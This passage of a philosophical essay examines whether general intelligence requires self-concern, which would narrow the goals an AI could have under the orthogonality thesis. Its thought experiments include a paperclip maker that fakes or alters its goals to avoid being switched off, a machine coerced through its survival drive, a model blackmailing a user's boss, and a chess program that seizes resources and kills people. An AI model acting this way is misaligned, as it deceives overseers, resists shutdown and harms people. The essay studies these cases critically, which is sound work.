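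AIXI's standing as the ideal of intelligence has also suffered since Armstrong called it the best possible agent of its kind. Its starting beliefs depend on the lengths of programs, and therefore on the choice of programming language. Leike and Hutter prove that a perverse choice can convince AIXI that any departure from some arbitrary policy will bring zero reward forever. AIXI then sticks to that policy unless it expects almost no reward from it, so it never discovers its mistake. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI also doesn't consider worlds that contain a second AIXI, so the usual proofs that it will do well don't apply there.

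The objection is right about AIXI, which removes some evidence for the thesis, but it doesn't show that limited computing power restricts which goals a mind can have. Yudkowsky points to later work on agents that can reason about themselves, which researchers can still give any goal. As of early 2017, these agents were impractical because the computing time they needed grew doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they considered. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who rejects the thesis must believe that researchers can make such designs practical only for certain goals.

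This is close to the survival reading, though Yudkowsky means it to sound implausible. On that reading, a limited mind can skip the exhaustive search only because some things already matter to its survival. His challenge is still useful because it shows that supporters of the reading have to explain why a paperclip goal couldn't guide the same shortcuts.

### From ideal agents to real ones

Armstrong tries to extend the argument from AIXI to real machines with a thought experiment. He supposes that a super-agent with AIXI's impossible resources and some goal G has to design an AI that could exist in our world and would achieve G. The super-agent would find the most effective design, and that design would be the intelligent agent with goal G that the thesis requires.

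Armstrong lists what someone who denies the orthogonality thesis would have to believe about some goal G, and he finds all of it extraordinary. A human society with a million years and huge resources would fail to design an efficient agent with goal G. Neither training by reward nor evolution could produce such an agent. A rich society would fail to achieve G even if it badly wanted to.

Supporters of the survival reading don't have to believe the last item. People care about their own survival, and they would still make many paperclips if aliens paid them to. The survival reading rules out only an intelligent agent that cares about paperclips and not about itself. The other items do follow from it, but they show that the claim is strong, not that it is false. If such an agent is impossible, a million years of work wouldn't produce one, just as it wouldn't produce a perpetual motion machine.

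The super-agent's best design might also be a machine that cares about its own survival and makes paperclips in order to survive. Armstrong would probably say that this machine has the paperclip goal, because he counts an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. But in Bostrom's terms, the machine's final goal is survival, and making paperclips is only a means to it. Armstrong's argument therefore gives more support to the claim that intelligent machines could do almost anything than to the claim that they could have almost any final goal.

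The same gap appears in one of his proposals for what designers could build. He first argues that they could copy any goal a human has had, and his examples include saints, serial killers and "instinctive accountants". To get stranger goals, he suggests putting a gunman and a hostage in the same machine. The gunman is a simple program that checks whether the number of paperclips is rising and erases the rest of the system if it isn't. The hostage is a capable AI that values its own survival above all else, so it puts all its ability into making paperclips.

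If the survival reading is correct, every capable AI has the weakness that this design exploits. The complete system would behave much like Bostrom's paperclip maker, even though the only part that could plan would want only to stay alive. Armstrong adds that a hostage with a human-like mind would soon come to share the gunman's goal, as some real hostages do. Making paperclips would then be a final goal for a mind that began by caring about itself.

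### A paperclip maker that changes its mind

Miller and colleagues give a counterexample to the strong thesis, which covers every environment. In it, a machine wants only paperclips, and its nervous programmers can switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they know it would break the promise once it no longer feared them. So it rewrites its utility function, the rule that scores outcomes for it, to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes. The machine will make more paperclips with these divided goals than if it were switched off, so the change is good by its original standard.

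The machine would do better still by only pretending to change, so the example works only if others can at least partly see its utility function. The machine must also care how they treat it. A machine far more powerful than everyone around it would have no reason to change, and Miller and colleagues accept the thesis in that environment. Their preprint was titled *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, and they added the word "strong" to the title when they published the paper.

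In their most extreme environment, many equally advanced machines compete for barely enough resources, and any machine that falls slightly behind dies. Each can gain an advantage by giving up a little more of its original goal to become a more attractive ally or a more frightening enemy. Miller compares this to a puzzle he sets his students, in which Lord Voldemort offers to save the 70% of a starving city who mutilate themselves the most. To have a chance of being saved, everyone has to mutilate themselves almost to the point of death. Similarly, the machines give up almost everything they once wanted and may all end up with nearly the same utility function, one designed for survival.

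The example defeats the strong thesis, but that thesis is easy to defeat, since a tyrant who destroyed every machine that wanted paperclips would also defeat it. The example doesn't show that a mind with only that goal is impossible, because the machine wanted only paperclips at the start. It also doesn't support the idea that relevance requires concern, because these machines could tell what was relevant before they valued survival for its own sake. They came to value survival because of pressure from their competitors, which affects which goals last rather than which goals a mind could have.

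### Four kinds of restriction

If relevance requires concern, this could limit an intelligent agent's goals in several ways. *Exclusion* would make some goals impossible. *Inclusion* would give every agent a particular goal, such as survival, alongside any others it had. *Derivation* would require every goal to serve self-maintenance, making survival the only final goal. *Convergence* would make agents' goals more alike as their intelligence rose. The table shows which versions of the thesis each restriction would defeat.

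| | Nearly every pair is possible | Nearly every pair is possible in any environment | No goal adds difficulty of its own | Goals and intelligence show no tendency to go together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exclusion** | Only if it covers a large class of goals | Only if it covers a large class of goals | Yes, even with one achievable goal | Yes, but only slightly if few goals are excluded |
| **Inclusion** | Only if "final goal" means everything the agent ultimately wants | Only if "final goal" means everything the agent ultimately wants | Yes | Yes |
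| **Derivation** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Convergence** | Only if no agent could resist it | Yes, if some environment forces it | Yes, if resisting it takes extra work | Yes |

A single goal that no intelligent agent could have is enough to defeat Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis. Switching a machine off is easy, and anyone paid to do it could work out how. If no intelligent agent could have its own shutdown as its only goal, then creating an agent with that goal would be harder than working out how to achieve it, which Yudkowsky denies.

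Inclusion is the hardest case to judge because "final goal" is ambiguous. If it means one of the things an agent wants for its own sake, every goal might still be available, with survival added. If it means everything the agent ultimately wants, no intelligent agent could have making paperclips as its final goal. Bostrom's examples fit the second meaning, since he describes a machine whose "sole fundamental goal" is to count grains of sand. Inclusion would make that machine impossible, even though one that also valued its own survival would behave very similarly.

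Armstrong's best arguments are against convergence. He quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. He also points out that designers with an unusual goal would do all they could to stop their machine from drifting away from it, so convergence would have to happen even when people knew about it and were trying to prevent it. He admits that this works less well against the idea that large categories of goals are out of reach.

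The survival reading is closer to that second idea. Even a bacterium has self-concern, so on this reading self-concern comes before intelligence, and agents don't drift towards it as they become more intelligent. Designers who wanted a pure paperclip maker wouldn't need to guard against such drift, but without self-concern their machine would never become intelligent.

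## The argument from concern to a narrower range of goals

Suppose that a machine without self-concern could never become intelligent. It doesn't yet follow that there is any limit on what else the machine could want. Reaching that conclusion takes a longer argument:

1. General intelligence requires the ability to tell what is relevant in open-ended situations.
2. This ability requires concern of the agent's own.
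3. Such concern is, at root, self-concern.
4. Self-concern is a final goal.
5. Any other final goal must grow out of self-concern or fit with it.
6. Therefore, an intelligent agent's final goals cannot be arbitrary.

Premises 1 to 4 lead only to inclusion, the claim that every intelligent agent would value its own existence for its own sake. That claim rules out Bostrom's pure paperclip maker but puts no new limits on an agent's other goals.

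The argument depends mostly on premise 5, because it is the only premise about those other goals. Its effect depends on how one understands it. If other goals have to fit with self-concern, then goals that conflict with it are impossible, which is exclusion. If they have to grow out of self-concern in the sense of always serving it, then survival is the only final goal, which is derivation. But a goal can also grow out of self-concern without serving it, just as childhood holidays can explain an adult's love of the sea without being what the adult loves. If premise 5 means only this, it limits how an agent can acquire its goals but not which goals it can have.

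### Getting as far as self-concern

Premise 1 is the easiest to accept, as long as nobody settles the matter by definition. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) notes that a popular definition of intelligence, the ability to satisfy goals in a wide range of environments, already treats intelligence as separable from goals. It favors an approach in which having a body implies having certain goals. Anyone who starts from that approach doesn't need the argument. The argument is interesting because it starts from skill at planning, which is what Bostrom means by intelligence, and is meant to reach a conclusion he rejects.

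In support of premise 2, Jaeger and colleagues write that what is relevant to an organism depends on its goals and on what helps or hinders them. This is plausible, but it is equally true of any goal. They bring in survival by adding that an organism has to keep producing itself, which gives it "a lower bound for normativity", meaning that the right thing to do is, at the very least, whatever keeps it alive. But a lower bound is only a minimum, and it doesn't settle what other goals the organism has. Jaeger and colleagues themselves describe organisms as dividing their efforts among a range of goals, so one can accept their case for premise 3 and still reject premise 5.

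Bruiger (2021) gives a different reason for premise 3 in *The Value Alignment Problem*. He argues that an agent with no stake in survival has no reason to prefer changing the world to changing its own goal or its picture of the world. A machine that has to keep a room at 20 degrees could heat the room or tamper with the thermometer, but an animal that fooled itself about food would starve.

This is a real problem for anyone designing an AI, but self-concern doesn't obviously solve it. A robot that cared only about its own survival, and judged its safety by a battery gauge, could jam the gauge too. It would soon stop working, and natural selection would remove any animal that made the same mistake. That explains why few animals make the mistake, but not that only a survival goal can prevent it.

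Premise 4 is less obvious than it looks, because concern is a condition, while a goal is something an agent pursues. Things can go badly for a cell even if it doesn't pursue safety as such. But by Armstrong's generous test, which depends only on the outcomes an agent reaches, a bacterium probably does have the goal of staying alive. So we can assume that premise 4 is true as well.

### What has to fit with survival

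Bruiger states the strongest version of the conclusion. He defines an agent as a system that produces and maintains itself, and writes that an agent's existence is its "unique final goal" and that the orthogonality thesis is "simply untrue" of genuine agents. He counts everything else as a tool, whose goals belong to its programmers. In his view, Deep Blue, the chess computer, would take over the internet to improve its chess only if someone told it to, which would be "an insane human decision".

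This is the purest form of derivation, but Bruiger makes two concessions that weaken it. He accepts that people pursue goals that seem independent of their survival and sometimes contrary to it. He also accepts that the freedom to adopt any goal is "true in principle as an ideal", though he says that in fact people remain strongly motivated by their bodily needs. But Bostrom's thesis is only about what is possible in principle, so it is compatible with any account of what usually motivates people.

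Bruiger also says that superintelligent tools could exist without being agents. If so, a system could be extremely intelligent with no self-concern, and the argument would fail at premise 2. Such a tool could still harm people who were in its way, even if its goal really belonged to a programmer.

Cannon makes a more moderate claim, that a being's values depend on what is relevant to it, which in turn depends on the kind of being it is. He concludes that an AI made more like a human being would come to share human values. But he admits that this is not guaranteed, since people are very alike and have still built nuclear weapons that threaten them all. If the kind of being settled every value, two people could never want different things. Cannon's argument therefore supports at most the claim that a being's nature narrows the range of values it can have.

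The need to survive may not narrow the range of goals much. Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, argues that norms based on survival can only prohibit states that threaten the system, and that there are "no differences of value" among the many states in which it would survive. Someone with a free afternoon and no pressing needs could paint or count paperclips, and the need to stay alive gives no reason to choose one over the other.

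Barrett thinks Di Paolo's idea of adaptivity doesn't remove the difficulty. An adaptive system can detect that it is drifting towards danger, but it aims only to restore itself, never to become something new. Barrett doubts that the value of mere persistence can "scale up" to explain creativity and enjoyment.

Barrett intends this as a problem for the enactive approach, which may need a richer idea of value, but it is also a problem for premise 5. If the need to survive only rules things out, it is compatible with any goal an agent can pursue safely, and making paperclips is no more dangerous to the agent than making shoes. The agent might still be unable to dismantle itself to make a few more paperclips. But that is a limit on how it ranks paperclips against its own existence, and it would hold only if self-concern always came first, which premises 1 to 4 do not establish.

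### How taste stands in for death

Heylighen, who has made the most direct recent case against separating intelligence from values, begins with evolution. Natural selection removes animals that eat poisonous berries, but only by killing them. An animal with a sense of taste can spit out a bitter berry and live. Donald Campbell, who founded the study of knowledge as a product of evolution, called a mechanism of this kind a vicarious selector, meaning that it stands in for natural selection by rejecting a bad option before it kills the animal.

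According to Heylighen, the earliest such selector is the cell membrane, which lets in food and keeps out poison. Evolution later added others, such as pain, which makes an animal pull back from a thorn before it suffers serious harm. An animal that can see a thorn bush and imagine stepping into it can avoid even the pain. The later selectors are more abstract and act further in advance, but all of them stand in for natural selection.

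In Heylighen's view, this is how values act as filters for relevance. Vision concentrates on dangers and opportunities and largely ignores the background. A foul taste is both a judgement that the food is bad and a prediction that eating it will make the animal ill. Dennett's robot R2D1 was still sorting facts when the bomb went off, and an animal would have the same problem if it built a complete, neutral model of its surroundings before asking which parts were good or bad.

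Heylighen concludes that separating intelligence from values brings back the frame problem. Decision theory uses one set of variables for what an agent knows and another for what it wants, and either set can change without the other. He regards this separation as a mathematical convenience that doesn't describe any intelligence able to cope with the real world.

### How a filter shrinks the search

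Heylighen supports this with his figures of 30<sup>60</sup> possible chess games and 10<sup>2000</sup> possible 500-word answers. The totals are so large because each step multiplies the number of possibilities. Two turns of chess allow 900 sequences and four allow 810,000, while two words from the 10,000-word vocabulary he assumes make 100 million pairs. He calls the figure for answers a low estimate because language models typically choose among about ten times as many words and word fragments, which would raise it to 10<sup>2500</sup>.

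Now suppose the chess player has a rough sense of which moves are promising. Judging 30 moves at each of 60 turns takes only 1,800 judgements. A writer who judged all 10,000 words at each of 500 places would make 5 million judgements, which a computer can do easily. Heylighen calls this method hill-climbing. The agent takes whichever next step looks like an improvement, and goes back if it reaches a dead end. He points out that this works only if the agent can evaluate the next step and not just the final result.

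The figures are therefore strong evidence that an intelligent agent needs a filter, but not that it needs any particular one. A player who wants to win faces the same number of possible games as a parent who wants to lose to a child without being obvious about it. Both need a sense of progress, but it doesn't have to be about staying alive.

A program can learn such a sense from experience. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* points to programs that became better than any human at chess and Go through trial and error. It also describes a hypothetical agent that works online for a human partner, who can give it any goal, such as making a certain amount of money by a deadline. The agent might sell code fixes, data processing and small programs, track which brought the highest return, and put more effort into that one. The return would be its filter, and it could learn a different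 one if its partner changed the goal the next day. The paper accepts that intelligence requires ranking states as better or worse, but holds that even "an uncaring computer algorithm" could be intelligent.

Making money is an unusually easy case, because every sale shows the agent how well it is doing. A goal that gave no sign of progress until the very end would be much harder to pursue. For example, an agent trying to open a safe with a 100-digit combination could not improve its guesses gradually if it got no hint when some of the digits were right. The explosion of possibilities may therefore put some goals beyond the reach of even a very intelligent agent. But these are goals that give too little feedback, whether or not they have anything to do with survival, and making paperclips gives plenty.

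### Could one goal override all the others?

Heylighen also argues that an intelligent machine wouldn't work if a single utility function overrode every other consideration. The machine would be less flexible, and it would look for ways to raise its score without doing what its designers wanted, much as scientists who are judged by how many papers they publish split their results into many thin ones. It would also ignore ideas that didn't contribute directly to its goal, including some that would have turned out to be useful.

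Heylighen's main objection is that the frame problem would return. If the paperclip maker set out to eliminate every possible obstacle, its list would include hurricanes, rust, termites, nesting birds, software bugs and sunspots, and would never be complete. It would also have to consider how its remedies affected each other. Replacing wood with metal to keep out termites would increase the risk of rust, and replacing the metal with concrete would bring the risk of concrete rot. He concludes that no amount of intelligence could achieve such a goal.

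An agent with one final goal doesn't need to list every possible obstacle to it, which nobody could do anyway. For example, a factory owner who cares only about money can buy insurance, hire a maintenance crew and call an exterminator when someone finds termites, all without such a list.

Heylighen gives good reasons to think that an intelligent agent needs many local standards, but such an agent could still have only one final goal. His own account of evolution shows how. Animals have many selectors, such as taste, pain and fear, and none of them calculates the animal's overall chances. Yet he describes them all as stand-ins for one fundamental value, fitness, which consists of survival, growth and reproduction. A paperclip maker could similarly have an alarm for fire, a preference for cheap steel and a curiosity about alloys, all learned because they led to more paperclips.

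Heylighen's objection would also apply to survival. The things that might kill an animal or destroy a machine are as endless as the things that might interrupt the production of paperclips. If an endless list of obstacles made a single overriding goal unworkable, survival couldn't be an overriding goal either, and derivation would be false. Heylighen could accept this, because he thinks organisms have many values that often conflict and that the conflict helps them adapt. For example, people eat without restraint when they are hungry and remember their diets when they are less hungry. But a defender of derivation can't rely on his objection, because it would also rule out derivation.

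A more modest version of his point is that an agent that constantly acts on local standards might come to care about some of them for their own sake. The paperclip maker might come to value well-run machinery, or staying switched on, even when these no longer helped it make paperclips. This would make it harder to build a perfectly single-minded agent or to keep it that way, but the extra goals would depend on what the agent's work had required.

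### Whose values does a language model use?

Language models are the hardest case for the argument, and they are central to Heylighen's own argument. He describes them as intelligent but without any drive to maintain themselves. If the electricity failed, a model would stop, and the data centre's staff would have to restore the supply. A model's goals come from its users, and its sense of relevance comes from the values in human writing.

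A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly choose a word like "wrong". If a user asks for a system that maximises paperclip production, the model will suggest machinery and materials. It might even come up with a technique that could turn living tissue into paperclips. But Heylighen puts the probability of it suggesting human flesh at zero, because almost nothing people have written would make this a plausible next step. He allows that commentaries on Bostrom's thought experiment may be an exception.

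If Heylighen is right about how these models work, premises 2 and 3 are false, because the models can tell what is relevant in conversations on almost any topic without any concern of their own. He concludes more generally that intelligence needs "some in-built valuation mechanism". This is only the standard reading of the claim that relevance requires concern, and Bostrom can accept that reading.

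A defender of the argument could reply that the models borrow their concern from the people who wrote the texts they learned from. Those people had lives to protect, so a model's sense of relevance still depends indirectly on self-concern. That may be true, but it weakens the argument, because the concern no longer has to belong to the agent whose goals are in question. A sense of relevance learned from people protecting their lives would be just as useful to an agent that wanted to harm them.

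Heylighen thinks the borrowed values restrict a model's goals in another way, by making its answers ethical by default. This is why he says the orthogonality thesis "does not apply" to language models. But some of his examples suggest that the link between knowledge and good values is weak. He wants developers to train models to refuse certain requests, because users may ask for bomb-making instructions or a blackmail note. A model that needs this training can already identify the facts relevant to making a bomb.

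He also worries that a model trying to save a user's job might search for incriminating information about the user's boss and use it for blackmail. Here, as in Bostrom's story, the goal is innocent and the model finds a harmful way to achieve it. Yet he treats blackmail as likely enough to guard against and gives paperclips made of human flesh a probability of zero. The difference is presumably that people often write about blackmail and hardly ever about turning each other into paperclips. If so, the filter favours what people commonly describe, including their crimes, and not only what they approve of.

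Even if language models always gave ethical answers, this would reflect what they learned from. Bostrom's thesis allows for predictable links between what a system learns from and the values it acquires. The thesis would be undermined only if no equally capable system could have learned different values.

Heylighen's closing warning fits this better than it fits the survival reading. If AI agents could copy themselves with variations, selection would favour those that spread most successfully. They might then develop drives of their own and compete with people for electricity. On this account, an intelligent system can lack self-concern, and its descendants can later acquire it through selection, not because intelligence requires it.

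### Where a goal comes from and what it is about

The animal that spits out a bitter berry also shows the flaw in the strongest version of premise 5. Animals can taste bitterness because this helped their ancestors survive, but the animal is avoiding the bitter taste, not a threat to its survival. It would spit out a harmless berry that tasted just as bad, and Heylighen notes that it may eat a poisonous one that tastes sweet. The drive is useful because it responds to taste, so the animal doesn't have to know anything about poison.

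Every value could therefore originate in self-concern and still be about almost anything. Arguments from biology often establish only where values originate. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026), for example, says that living things set their own goals, and it lists the "creative generation of new goals" among their abilities. This is a claim about where the goals come from. If an organism can create really new goals, its need to survive can't have determined them in advance.

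Some enactivists go further and describe norms that don't come from metabolism. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese (2019), in *The Enactive Approach to Habits*, explain that a habit can sustain itself somewhat as a cell does, because each performance helps bring about the next and the habit may die out if its surroundings no longer support it. Habits operate "within the boundaries of metabolic viability", because an animal must be alive to have habits, but those boundaries don't determine which habits it forms. For example, there may be several equally good ways of getting food, and an animal will usually settle on one and keep using it.

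Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese describe two computer simulations of this process. The first, from *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, has a simple agent and a light source. The agent settled into stable patterns of movement, although the researchers had given it no rewards or internal picture of its surroundings. In the second, the agent could also sense its own blood sugar. In several runs, the only patterns that lasted kept its blood sugar within safe limits.

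The second result gives some support to the idea that other goals have to fit with survival. If an agent's behaviour depends on a bodily signal, habits that keep the signal steady are more likely to last. But the simulation didn't cover how unhealthy habits arise, which Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese say needs further work. As an example of such a habit, they mention a person who died of exhaustion after playing a video game for two days.

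A habit could give a machine something to lose even if it has no metabolism. *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* compares a robot's habit, which must keep sustaining itself, to a cell, which must avoid decay, and says this opens up the possibility of "having a problem of your own". Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher (2007) write in *Horizons for the Enactive Mind* that a creature makes sense of its world to continue its "self-generated identity or identities", and they allow for such identities at many levels. *Levels and Norm-Development* says that the self-organisation of brain, body and environment also lets living things carry out tasks "unrelated to" basic needs.

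This doesn't prove that a paperclip maker is possible, because a habit isn't necessarily a final goal. People who bite their nails don't usually value nail-biting for its own sake. But if the self in self-concern can be a pattern of activity, that pattern could be making paperclips, and premise 3 no longer implies concern for biological survival in particular.

The origin of a drive can still affect what it is likely to be about. Natural selection tends to remove animals whose drives kill them before they reproduce, so few animals are strongly attracted to fire or cliffs. Boudry and Friederich (2025) similarly argue in *The Selfish Machine* that any intelligent aliens probably owe their existence ultimately to natural selection, even if another species designed them, and so may well be selfish and hungry for power, "unless they have completely left behind their evolutionary origins". As this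 exception implies, natural selection makes some goals more likely without making the others impossible.

To show that premise 5 narrows the range of possible goals, its defenders would have to show that a mind can't tell what is relevant if it cares about something other than itself. The sense of taste suggests that it can, because taste helps an animal choose its food even though the animal cares only about the flavour.

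## Concern as a condition of intelligence and reason as a judge of goals

The argument from concern is a constitutive objection to the orthogonality thesis. On this view, concern is part of what makes a system intelligent, so a system without concern can't be an intelligent agent with a strange goal. Heylighen takes this view when he calls evolved intelligence "inherently value-laden". Philosophers more often raise the rationalist objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would realize some goals aren't worth having and give them up.

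The two objections are easy to confuse because both imply that no brilliant machine would want only paperclips. But a rationalist can accept a paperclip maker about as clever as an average engineer, since it may not have thought hard enough yet. If the constitutive objection is right, a machine with no self-concern couldn't be even that clever.

### Would a great reasoner keep making paperclips?

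The rationalist argument starts from moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. A machine more intelligent than any person would presumably know a great deal of mathematics, which people discover by reasoning rather than observation. If reasoning can reach mathematical truths, perhaps it can also reach truths about what is worth pursuing. The machine would then see that happiness matters and paperclips don't, and it would change its plans.

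A case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom also discusses, makes this more persuasive. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than the mildest pain next Wednesday, although when Tuesday comes he minds the agony as much as anyone would. He hasn't got any facts wrong, yet his preference seems irrational, and a rationalist expects a better reasoner to drop it. For the rationalist, wanting nothing but paperclips would be a similar mistake on a larger scale.

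Bostrom answers that he wrote "intelligence" and not "rationality" for this reason. Parfit's man might be a superb planner who gets all his dental work booked for Tuesdays. If he lacks something, it isn't skill at prediction or at finding means to ends. Bostrom adds that even if some moral facts move anyone who fully understands them, a machine could plan superbly without the faculty needed to understand them.

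The forum essay *the domain of orthogonality* disagrees, and argues that self-motivating moral truths would rule out much of Bostrom's graph of possible minds. It does seem odd that a machine could master physics, law and human psychology but fail to understand ethics. To manipulate people, it would have to know what they consider fair, cruel or shameful, and why.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung defends the orthogonality thesis without assuming that a superintelligence would lack moral knowledge. A superintelligence, meaning a machine far more capable than people at almost everything, might give the best answers to questions about what one ought to do and write the best ethics papers. But the orthogonality thesis is about goals, and knowing what is right is different from wanting to do it. A machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips has no motive to do what is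 right. It also has a reason to keep that goal, because it would make fewer paperclips if it wanted something else.

People do change their goals after reflection, so a defender of the thesis has to explain why a machine would be different. Dung suggests that people's real final goals are biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody abandons by thinking about them. Dung also suggests that an AI's goals may come from a training process separate from its reasoning, which may not be true of people. The first suggestion is awkward for a defender, because if the only goals people can't reason their way out of are the ones that keep them alive, then humans are much as we would expect on the survival reading.

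Dung also considers the philosopher Peter Railton's idea that learning to respond well to evidence and learning to respond well to moral considerations may depend on each other. Railton draws partly on the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, machines that became highly intelligent would usually acquire good moral abilities in the process, though they might still not be motivated to act on them.

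### What the moral argument needs

Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, examined moral realism as one of four possible weak points in Bostrom's account of AI goals, and found the criticisms far from conclusive. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, lists three claims the rationalist needs: an objectively true morality exists, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it, and any such agent that learns it will act on it. Häggström calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order.

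The last requirement is a strong form of moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. Dung cites a 2020 survey of specialists in the foundations of ethics, in which 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower.

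In any case, Dung argues, even strong internalism wouldn't protect anyone, because it is a claim about which judgements count as moral. Internalists usually accept that a professor of ethics could give excellent advice and never feel the slightest pull to follow it. They deny only that the professor is sincerely making moral judgements. Likewise, they would have to say that a superintelligence that announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips didn't really mean "wrong", but this would not make it any less dangerous.

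### Does "intelligence" change its meaning?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, approach the matter from another direction. Cannon, who also wrote the enactive paper on value alignment, and Müller criticise an argument that relies on the orthogonality thesis:

1. People may well build a superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. An agent of any intelligence could have any goals.
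3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could lead to human extinction.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In premise 1 it means general intelligence, which is what people have, only more of it. In premise 2 it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. This shift in meaning makes the argument invalid. The same mistake would let us argue that feathers are light, nothing light is dark, and so no feathers are dark, where "light" first refers to weight and then to color. Saying that general intelligence includes the instrumental kind doesn't solve the problem, because the thesis would then hold for only one part of a general intelligence, and the other parts might still limit its goals.

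Müller and Cannon therefore try to use a single meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If it means general intelligence, premise 2 looks doubtful, because people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could one day wonder whether it was worth the trouble, and stop. Anyone who denies that a far more intelligent machine could do the same has to claim that intelligent agents can't reflect on their goals, wouldn't reflect on them, would never revise them, or would revise them without changing what they do. Müller and Cannon think the human example counts against all four claims.

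If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, premise 1 is doubtful. Even a strong chess program has no information about anything beyond its digital board, including what the pieces look like or what computer it runs on. Müller and Cannon ask how such a program could go beyond this frame and endanger anyone.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that does look beyond the game. Its designers tell it to maximise its chess performance, and it works out that it would do better with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity, and that it can't play if it doesn't survive. It may eventually decide that the safest course is to kill everybody. Müller and Cannon point out that this machine no longer treats its task as a matter of moving pieces. They regard the ability to switch between narrower and wider views of a problem as a mark of general intelligence.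 A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while a general has to keep deciding what the problem is, and may give up a battle to win the war. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and lose on purpose.

Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine that can widen its view this far couldn't also question its own goal. They imagine a vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo and list fourteen thoughts it might have. In the usual story, the program can have the first four, such as that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. It apparently can't have the other ten, such as that winning by better play is more honourable, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. The line between the two groups seems arbitrary to them.

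Müller and Cannon consider two ways of defending the line. The first is relativism. If no goal is better than any other, there is nothing to discover by reflecting on one's goals. But people who warn of an existential risk would then have to admit that extinction is bad only by their own standards, and Müller and Cannon complain that nobody who makes the argument has openly said so or defended it. The second defence is that a machine might see what it ought to do without being motivated to do it. They say this would need a lot of argument, some of which Dung's paper provides.

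### Häggström's reply

Häggström denies that there are two kinds of intelligence, because it is hard to think of any part of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal. A superintelligent machine could certainly reflect on its final goal, since people can, and it might sometimes do so. But suppose it considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead of making paperclips. It needs some test of which goal is better, and at that moment its goal is still to make paperclips. It will therefore compare the two by how many paperclips each leads to, and will usually carry on as before.

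There are exceptions. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful machine captures the paperclip maker, reads its code and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip the captor comes across. If it obeys, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips the size of Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. The paperclip maker would change its goal at once because doing so would result in more paperclips.

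The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why such an intelligent machine couldn't see beyond its narrow goal. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal could never have been simply to make paperclips, and must have been something like making paperclips until a worthier goal came along. Häggström admitted that this is a little circular. His answer assumes that a highly intelligent machine can have a stable goal of making paperclips, which the rationalist denies.

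Häggström's answer to the list of fourteen thoughts is more convincing. He distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true. A very intelligent machine can consider the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, but it is less likely than a stupid one to believe it. The same may apply to the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the claim is false, and the machine will be intelligent enough to reject it.

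That seems too quick, since people who say that killing is bad are not talking about Go. Häggström replies that "bad" might mean contrary to the Ten Commandments, or whatever lowers the world's balance of pleasure over suffering. The machine could then conclude that killing everyone would be bad and still not care, unless the Moral Realism Tall Order were true.

This refutes the rationalist part of Müller and Cannon's paper, unless the Tall Order is true. But their chess program also raises the question of how a machine could consider anything beyond the chessboard at all, even if it would never question its goal. Müller and Cannon themselves connect this question with the frame problem. The machine considers bribery because bribery would help it win, but that doesn't explain how it found the idea among the endless facts about banks, opponents and the weather.

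Häggström takes this ability for granted, since a superintelligent machine can by definition do whatever people can. The assumption is fair against Müller and Cannon, who grant for the sake of argument that an instrumental superintelligence is possible, but a supporter of the constitutive objection doesn't grant this.

Language models have made the question less mysterious than it was in 2021. AlphaGo had learned only Go, but a model trained on much of what people have written can discuss a chess move and the feelings of the child across the board in a single sentence. Heylighen would count this as a sense of relevance without self-concern, while Jaeger would consider it mimicry.

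### What a narrow definition can leave out

Bostrom's definition of intelligence is enough to answer the rationalist. If judging goals is a matter of rationality or wisdom, a machine can be hopeless at it and still have any amount of what Bostrom calls intelligence. The definition doesn't answer the constitutive objection, which is about prediction and planning, the skills that the definition keeps. If a good driver is defined as someone who arrives quickly and safely, a good driver can be rude but still has to be able to see. Supporters of the constitutive objection think that prediction and planning require concern in the same way that safe driving requires eyesight.

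Bostrom's other defences don't help much, since he also meant them as replies to the rationalist. He points out that a strong enough standing desire could make an agent pursue anything, whatever it came to believe about right and wrong. Such a desire would keep moral beliefs from controlling the agent, but that point doesn't explain how a desire for paperclips would make a strike at the steelworks stand out from the rest of the news. He also suggests that a machine might be so alien that it had nothing corresponding to a belief or a desire, but it would still have to find the relevant facts in time.

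A defender of the thesis can reply that the paperclip goal itself makes the strike relevant. That may well be true, but it is a claim about how minds find what is relevant, so the defender needs evidence for it and can't derive it from a definition of intelligence.

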